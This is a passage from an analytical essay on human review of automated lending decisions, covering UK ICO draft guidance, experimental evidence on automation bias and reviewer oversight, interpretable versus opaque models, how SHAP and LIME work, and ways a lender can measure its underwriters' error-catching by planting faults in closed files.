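The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (31 March 2026) says people involved before the decision should be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". This comes closer than the EU rules to asking a reviewer to understand the model. The ICO's list for people who intervene after the decision, in *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026), is almost the same but leaves out "logic". The omission may be accidental, but there is an argument for it. Someone reconsidering a refusal has the applicant's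 objection and evidence, whereas an underwriter reviewing a score before the decision must notice any problem without that help.

The draft doesn't define "logic". On a modest reading, the underwriter must know which inputs tend to raise the score and where the cut-off lies. On a strict reading, she must be able to follow how the model produced this applicant's score, which would rule out the boosted trees unless the lender gave her very good tools. The modest reading seems more likely, because the ICO asks organisations to assess profiling critically rather than avoid it, even though it acknowledges that profiling is often complex and that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the outcome. Profiling is also a poor measure of complexity, because a 12-input regression profiles applicants too.

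The ICO says a human must consider every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how that person was involved. The draft's criteria omit time per case, independence and penalties, so a lender would have to take those from the older audit advice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but may reject another with a click because of a low score. A lender could do the same by studying the applications it likes and confirming refusals with little scrutiny, even though refusals most need review.

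None of this guidance appears to be final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the final version would follow in the summer. The ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

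Under the new UK rules, a lender that prefers the boosted trees can treat its decisions as automated, explain each refusal and have a qualified person reconsider it on request. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant may need to know which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must normally respond to a challenge within a month. This approach is more honest than pretending that underwriters review every score, but an applicant who never objects gets no human review, so whether the lender treats her correctly depends on the model and on the specialists who examined it.

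## What experiments show about human reviewers

Experiments only partly support the assumption behind complexity-based approval, that reviewers challenge a model better when they can follow it. People are better at predicting the outputs of a simple, visible model, but in the most direct test they were worse at correcting its large errors. Reviewers have tended to do well when they had their own information about the case and knew how to use it, even if they could not see how the model worked.

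### Showing people the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 US crowd workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight inputs, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat, and the researchers matched the flats and rounded predictions across groups, so only the presentation of the model differed.

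The two-input model was:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The formula ignores bedrooms, so it overprices small flats with many bathrooms. It predicted $1.19 million for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced at about $1.5 million. Anyone who noticed the odd layout had reason to estimate a much lower price.

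In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people followed an eight-input model whose weights were hidden, although following it more closely would have improved their price estimates. On a three-bathroom flat that the model overpriced, people who could see the weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

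Seeing the model's weights had a real but small effect on how far people moved from the model's price. The published test statistics imply that it accounted for just under 1% of the variation in the first experiment and about 3% in the second. On the two-bathroom flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the weights and no warning corrected the model less than people who saw neither, but among those who saw the warning there was no significant difference.

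The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on whether people corrected the errors, which counts against a rule based on complexity. However, every model in the experiments was linear and had at most eight inputs, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of moving from a regression to 500 trees. The participants were also lay people who could not look anything up. A trained underwriter would probably do better, but the lender shouldn't assume that displaying all the regression's weights will help her notice a missed payment that belongs to someone else. A warning that the entry doesn't fit the rest of the file may help more.

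### Reviewers who corrected a hidden model

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 without explaining it or showing the inputs. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

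The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all marked cases but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They also made up for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.

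These staff did not need to follow the model to challenge it. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the family's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, though their retrospective study could not test it. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Staff may not have noticed any fault in the model and may simply have judged each family from the records. An underwriter could likewise use a credit file to correct a model's error without finding its cause.

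A randomised trial in another US child protection agency supports the same conclusion. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of about five social workers consult a risk score for some families and not for others, in a sample of 4,681. Where teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and the overall rate of investigation did not rise. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that having the score led them to focus on other information, such as recent changes in the family. The score came from a form of logistic regression, and the workers knew what went into it, so the trial doesn't show how well they would have worked with a more complex model. Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone, but this comparison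 relies on estimates because they could not legally or practically let the tool decide.

Reviewers can also give a score very little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. The officers did not simply follow the scores and may have ignored them. Because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether ignoring the scores would have been wise.

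Overriding a model isn't in itself evidence of skill. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to end up with worse hires. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that only some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Adding case details such as aggravating circumstances made it easier to predict the decisions of these judges, but not those of the judges who did worse. The better judges were apparently using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

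### Explanations and acceptance

A lender that chooses the boosted trees will probably give underwriters a post-hoc explanation of each score. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for the reviews and 65% for the questions). One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the recommendation.

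Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its chosen answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. Explanations did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious enough to teach people not to trust it.

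Those participants learned the right answer after every review. An underwriter may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. She therefore has fewer chances to discover that a convincing explanation was wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments. Neither the AI's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

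The result depended far more on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding people reduced its performance (g = −0.54). One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample shows both patterns. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

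A lender usually buys a complex model because it predicts defaults better than the lender's underwriters do, and adding a reviewer tends to reduce accuracy when the model outperforms the reviewer. An approver therefore needs to know how well reviewers perform without the model, as well as how well they understand it. The lender may still have reason to keep the reviewer, because underwriters may have documents that the model never received. The experiments also measured average performance, not whether an applicant can get a wrong entry corrected.

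### Professionals working with language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians who work in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers were wrong.

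Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

That second rate varied greatly with how physicians judged the sources. They resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers observed these judgements without varying the passages. They also had no comparison group without sources. The result still matters for the lender's third candidate. If the language model recommends refusing a loan and cites a line showing a payment to a betting company, the underwriter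 can confirm in seconds that the line exists. That may reassure her even if one £10 bet is no reason to refuse a loan.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate of harm among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistakes 29 times. The 7% is low partly because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

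Other trials with doctors fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

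None of these studies tested loan officers. None of them compared professionals reviewing a simple model with professionals reviewing a very complex one on the same cases, which is the comparison approval levels depend on.

### Automation bias and what reduces it

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an underwriter approves an applicant with a low-risk score without noticing that the payslip is forged. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an underwriter refuses an applicant although the address on the missed payment isn't the applicant's. Complexity-based approval mostly concerns commission errors, since avoiding them requires the reviewer to dispute an output. Omission errors are harder to find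 afterwards because nobody has a reason to reopen the file.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a widely cited review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explains automation bias as a problem of attention. People with a lot to do check less of what a machine has already checked. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected wrong ones less often if the correction took extra work. This is a further reason not to ask underwriters for written reasons only when they disagree with the AI.

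Experience does not reliably stop reviewers from relying too much on AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruitment study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters had stopped making an effort. Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI because reconciling its advice with their own reading was too demanding. If underwriters stopped using the boosted trees for the same reason, the lender would not get the accuracy it had paid for.

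The best-known remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the output. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, these methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, and the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives some support for having reviewers decide first. But three forcing methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

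Reviewers need more time if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation at the start. An underwriter with 11 minutes per application can't assess every file twice, so the lender could ask for a provisional decision only on applications that are near the cut-off or have unusual entries.

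Explanations can still help if they make an output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An underwriter could easily check an explanation such as "missed payment, 14 March, account ending 2208" by looking up the account, but probably couldn't do the same with a list of 20 importance scores.

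### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. He added that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

Much of the evidence supports him. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, where oversight is most needed. The experiments on explanations are not encouraging either.

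The child protection studies are the best evidence that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. Hotline staff in Allegheny County offset many wrong scores, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used a score without deferring to it, apparently to children's benefit. But these were trained staff with access to records, and in the trial they discussed each case as a group. An underwriter working alone with a target to meet may not do nearly as well.

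Green's point about false security holds despite that reply. A lender can require human review without ever finding out whether its underwriters catch the model's errors. His argument also applies to approval levels. A senior committee that accepts the boosted trees because "an underwriter reviews every decision" is relying on an ability that nobody has measured.

### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

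An override log can't supply that measurement because it records only the outputs that underwriters questioned, not the errors they missed. The lender can instead plant errors and see which ones underwriters miss. It copies closed applications for which the right decision is clear, introduces known faults into a few, runs the model and gives the files to underwriters as ordinary work. Mistakes don't harm applicants because the real cases are already closed.

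The faults should resemble real ones, such as another person's missed payment, a misread salary or a duplicated debt. Corrupting an input so that the model produces a wrong output is better than inventing a score, because a real fault leaves traces that a careful reviewer could find. Each fault has to be large enough to change the recommendation. Some should make good applicants look bad and others the reverse, so that the test covers both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

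Suppose 20 underwriters review 50 files each, and 100 of the 1,000 files contain a planted error. The results might be:

| | Underwriter accepts the output | Underwriter overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Output wrong (100 files) | 60 missed errors | 40 correct overrides |
| Output right (900 files) | 855 correct acceptances | 45 incorrect overrides |

The underwriters caught 40% of the errors and wrongly overrode 5% of the correct outputs. They corrected 40 decisions but spoiled 45, so their review added five errors overall. Real errors are likely to be rarer than planted ones, so the net effect in daily work could be worse. Chanda and colleagues reported corrections and wrong overrides separately because a rise in average accuracy can hide new errors. The lender should also record how long each review took, how serious the missed errors were, and whether the underwriter who overrode an output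 identified the actual fault.

To find out why a catch rate is low, the lender should have some underwriters assess the same files without seeing any score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends this kind of comparison, along with versions that show the AI's prediction with and without a rationale tied to evidence. If underwriters decide 70% of the faulty files correctly on their own but only 40% when they see the score, the score is misleading them, and the lender could try making them decide before they see it. If they get 40% right either way, they probably lack information, time or skill, and hiding the score won't help.

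The lender can test the premise behind approval levels by randomly assigning the same files to be reviewed with the regression or with the boosted trees, using only planted errors that change both models' recommendations. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate of about 30% to 50%. To have a good chance of telling 40% from 50%, the lender would need nearly 400 planted errors for each model, and more if a few underwriters account for most of the misses. A small lender may have to pool results from several rounds.

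Staff should know that the lender runs these tests, but not which files are in them. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, underwriters will learn to override anything that looks odd, which would raise both the catch rate and the number of incorrect overrides.

The method works less well when there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about discrimination, where the law judges fairness by context as well as statistics, so it is hard to prove that a machine swayed a reviewer towards the wrong result. In such cases the lender could use Lee and colleagues' design and show each underwriter a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. An underwriter whose decisions change with the score is relying on it heavily. If her decisions stay the same, she may be exercising judgement or may have stopped looking at the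 score, and only the planted errors can help to tell which.

The lender should report results for new underwriters separately. The Allegheny staff had learned to assess cases without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether people who started after the tool was introduced would do as well.

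## What is gained and lost by choosing an opaque model

A lender that has tested its underwriters knows roughly how many errors they catch. It also needs to know how many fewer errors the complex model makes before review. If the boosted trees barely beat the regression, the lender has little reason to accept a model that its underwriters can't follow. Researchers have long disagreed about how much accuracy is usually gained by using a more complex model.

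### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He favoured random forests, which grow many slightly different decision trees and combine their predictions by vote. On all ten datasets he tried, a forest made fewer errors than a single tree. The error rate fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. He gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised choosing the accurate model first and then trying to understand it.

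A story from Breiman's consulting work shows what people lose when they can't interpret a model. He presented a decision tree about delays in criminal cases to a group of Colorado judges, and one of its questions singled out a district with long delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. The judges could compare the tree with what they knew of their own courts and could have objected if it had looked wrong, which they couldn't have done with a model made of 100 trees.

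Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the fields on a loan application. She argued that once analysts have prepared such inputs properly, logistic regressions and short rule lists often do about as well as boosted trees and neural networks. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule model based on age and past crimes is equally accurate.

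Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the kind of project in which interpretability increases accuracy. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Breiman and Rudin were partly comparing different things. Breiman compared a forest with a single decision tree on fixed data, whereas Rudin compared complex models with the best simple model analysts could build after improving the data. Rudin's comparison is closer to what a lender should do, but it depends on analysts making that effort.

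Breiman's paper also contains an argument that supports Rudin. He pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs from 30, and that many of the resulting regressions have almost the same error while relying on different inputs. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If many models are about equally accurate, a simple one may well be among them.

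Rudin also objected to models with many inputs because people can make mistakes when entering them. If 1% of COMPAS entries contain a typing error, more than half of the surveys contain at least one. At the same rate, 11% of the lender's applications would contain an error if the model used 12 inputs, and 95% would if it used 300. Most of a lender's data arrives automatically, so its error rate may be lower, but that data can also be wrong, for example when a missed payment is matched to the wrong person.

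### Measured gaps on tabular data

Some interpretable models for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, are now stronger than a regression. One is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input, and usually a few for pairs of inputs, then adds up the results. An underwriter couldn't easily calculate its score by hand, but she could see on a chart how much each level of debt adds to it.

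EBMs perform about as well as boosted trees in some comparisons. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them on 40 datasets using AUC, which for a lender is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The EBM averaged 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two boosted-tree programs. Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM led by 0.9094 to 0.9080.

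*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found an equally small gap in predicting heart disease from survey answers. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best opaque model had 0.8440. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that opaque model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

Opaque models look much better on TabArena, a public benchmark. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and rated models with the Elo system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. The table uses ratings published for 99 entries in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and expected win rates calculated from those ratings. Each entry marked "ensembled" combines several versions of one model with different settings.

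| Model | Type | Elo rating | Expected to beat the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 98% of the time |
| CatBoost (tuned and ensembled) | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 70% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | Interpretable curves | 1,254 | – |
| Linear model (tuned and ensembled) | Regression | 988 | 18% |

A tabular foundation model is a neural network, usually trained on a huge number of artificial tables. The lender would give it past loans with their outcomes and a new application, and it would predict the new loan's outcome without further training. Such models led on smaller datasets in 2025 and now hold the top places on the whole benchmark. Rudin wrote before they existed, so her examples don't show that an interpretable model can match them.

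However, the ratings overstate what a lender would gain, because Elo counts wins and not margins. A model that beat the EBM by 0.001 on every dataset would be rated far above it. Erickson and colleagues also tested models without improving the inputs, the step that Rudin says closes the gap, and they left out data where the order in time matters, although a lender always predicts future loans from past ones.

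Developers' own rankings call for some caution too. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own foundation model, ranks one version of the model first on TabArena and the standard version second. Cheng and colleagues, who built a competing model, rank the standard version fourth and their own model eleventh.

The gap also depends on which simple model the lender tries. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat logistic regression on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.616 on a measure from 0 to 1. On the dataset with the largest gap, the regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. An ordinary decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 there, so most of the regression's shortfall was due to its linearity.

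*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models like the EBM do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. The lender can't easily tell in advance whether this is true of its loans. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the kind of task that includes predicting default, so the lender will have to try several methods on its own loans. The study also found that models forced to stay small took much longer to train.

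### Images and text

The gap is much larger for images. In Breiman's tests, a single tree misread 17.1% of handwritten digits, a forest 6.2% and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. One reason is that individual pixels mean nothing, so even a short list of questions about them would be hard to follow. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

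Text raises a similar problem for the lender, because its regression can't read a bank statement. For a fair comparison, a language model could extract a few figures from the statement, such as the date of the last salary and the number of returned payments, for the regression to use as inputs. If the regression then predicts default nearly as well as the language model's own recommendation, the language model's advantage was in reading the statement, and the lender doesn't need it to judge the applicant. An underwriter can check the extracted figures against the statement.

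### How SHAP and LIME work

A lender that chooses the boosted trees will probably add post-hoc explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore gives SHAP and LIME as common examples. Explanations can be global, showing which inputs matter most to the model overall, or local, showing which mattered for one output. In the regulator's fraud detection example, high transaction values may be the most important sign overall, yet the model may flag a small payment because of an unfamiliar location.

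LIME produces local explanations. It makes many altered copies of one application, runs them through the model, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They approximate how the boosted trees behave for applications similar to this one and may be wrong for others.

SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to share a team's earnings among its members. A Shapley value is the average amount that an input adds to the prediction, over every order in which the inputs could be added:

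$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any set of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a small boosted-tree model has two inputs, a recent missed payment and heavy use of a credit limit. Its average prediction is a 4% chance of default. If only the missed payment is known, the prediction is 12%. If only the credit use is known, it is 11%, and with both it is 14%. There are two possible orders:

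| Order of adding the inputs | Missed payment adds | Credit use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then credit use | 8 points | 2 points |
| Credit use, then missed payment | 3 points | 7 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5.5 points | 4.5 points |

The two values add up to 10 points, the difference between 4% and 14%. With 300 inputs there are more than $10^{90}$ possible groups, so software has to estimate the values or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. It also has to fill in unknown inputs, often with values from other applicants. Different choices can give different explanations of the same score.

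### Where explanations mislead

Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 10%, and the missed payment in this example belongs to somebody else. An underwriter who sees "missed payment: 5.5 points" might subtract it from 14%, get 8.5% and expect to approve the loan. But the model predicts 11% without the missed payment, so the lender would still refuse. The Shapley value is correct by its own definition, but it is the missed payment's share of the whole difference between this prediction and the average, which isn't the same as the effect of removing the missed payment.

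LIME could produce a different explanation for the same applicant. If it used only copies with at most one of the two entries changed, it would give the missed payment 3 points and the credit use 2. The underwriter would then see two explanations that differ by almost a factor of two on the missed payment, even though neither method is faulty.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reviewer can't tell which those are. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats the warning for SHAP and LIME, and favors inherently interpretable models when the stakes are high.

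An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The example shows that an approximation can't reliably identify the inputs behind an output, though it doesn't settle whether COMPAS treats Black defendants fairly. Rudin also showed that the areas of an image highlighted to explain why a network labelled it a husky looked essentially the same as those highlighted for the label "flute".

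Her argument is strongest against methods such as LIME that substitute a second model for the original. Some narrower explanations are exactly true. For example, the lender can rerun an application without the missed payment and report that the prediction falls from 14% to 11%, although this covers only one change.

An interpretable model accurately shows how it calculates its output, but it may still be wrong about borrowers. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate models in the same family as the EBM can learn contradictory patterns. Models that relied on only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. An underwriter reading a clear curve should remember that an equally accurate model might have produced a different one.

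### What a reviewer can use

An underwriter can use SHAP or LIME to decide which inputs to check. By the earlier estimate, she has time for at most 67 of the boosted trees' 300 inputs. If the missed payment is among the five inputs with the largest SHAP or LIME values, she will probably look at it first and may notice that the address is wrong.

She can't tell from the explanation whether the entry is true, or whether the model gives it too much weight. The explanation also doesn't show what the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, the lender's underwriter could read a list of 20 important inputs without realising that the model has no information about an applicant's new job.

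Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong outputs, as described earlier, so the lender should also let the underwriter change an entry and rerun the model. She could then see that removing the missed payment isn't enough.

Specialists can get more from these methods by looking at many outputs together. If the time of day when people apply turns out to be one of the most important inputs, specialists can investigate why and test the model without it.

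### Making developers justify complexity

The Singapore regulator reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and found that most required developers to justify choosing a more complex AI model over a simpler or conventional one. Some also required developers to build a simpler or conventional model, called a challenger, to measure how much performance the complex one adds.

The banks also had a statistical reason to prefer simpler models. A model with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits noise in its training data and then performs badly on new cases. Banks generally favoured less complex models unless there was a clear case against them, or restricted the complex ones, for example by limiting the number and depth of trees. They also tested models on data from a later period than the training data.

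All the banks had added explainability to their development standards. Developers generally had to identify the most important inputs, judge whether these made sense to the business or to users, and give extra reasons for keeping any that didn't. Some banks set a minimum level of explainability for each use. Credit decisions could face the strictest standard, which required that users could easily see which inputs drove each prediction. Other banks let the model's users and owners choose an acceptable level and justify it.

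The regulator presented these as good practices, not requirements. When a bank lets users and owners choose the level, the people choosing may benefit from using the model, so someone independent needs to read their justifications.

A challenger is informative only if the developers try to make it good. Rudin criticized comparisons of a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network, and developers who want to use boosted trees have little incentive to improve a regression. The lender could ask somebody else to build the challenger, require an EBM as well as a regression, and give each model the same data and similar effort. Rudin also thinks opaque models can be useful as a baseline. If the boosted trees do much better than the regression, analysts can look for the pattern that the regression misses and add it as an input.

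The lender should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the complexity. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and choosing a complex one only if the gain is both significant and relevant. Suppose the regression makes 800 errors on 10,000 past loans and the trees make 700. If the two disagree on 500 loans, the regression is wrong on 300 of those and the trees on 200. The difference of 100 errors has a margin of error of about 44, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 loans with the same proportions, the difference would be 10 with a margin of error of about 14, and the lender couldn't tell whether the trees were better.

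### Counting the errors that remain

Even if the trees really do make 100 fewer errors than the regression, that advantage may disappear once underwriters review the outputs, because they may catch a smaller share of the complex model's errors. Suppose they catch 30% of the regression's errors but only 10% of the trees' errors (both rates are invented). That leaves 560 of the regression's 800 errors and 630 of the trees' 700. The trees would leave fewer errors only if underwriters caught more than 20% of the trees' errors.

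Underwriters also overturn some correct outputs, and there are far more correct outputs than errors. If $E$ is the number of errors in $N$ outputs, $r$ the share of errors that underwriters catch and $w$ the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override, the number of wrong decisions after review is

$$E(1 - r) + (N - E)w$$

Suppose reviewers wrongly override 2% of the regression's correct outputs but only 1% of the trees', because they are less willing to overrule a model they can't follow.

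| Out of 10,000 applications | Regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 800 | 700 |
| Errors that underwriters catch | 240 | 70 |
| Errors left | 560 | 630 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 184 | 93 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 744 | 723 |

The trees now produce slightly fewer errors, because deferring to a model prevents bad overrides as well as good ones. They do even better without review, at 700 errors, since underwriters correct 70 of the trees' errors and introduce 93 new ones. If the lender's own figures looked like this, it would have to improve the review or stop presenting it as a way of reducing errors. Dropping the review would make the decisions solely automated, and so subject to the legal conditions on such decisions.

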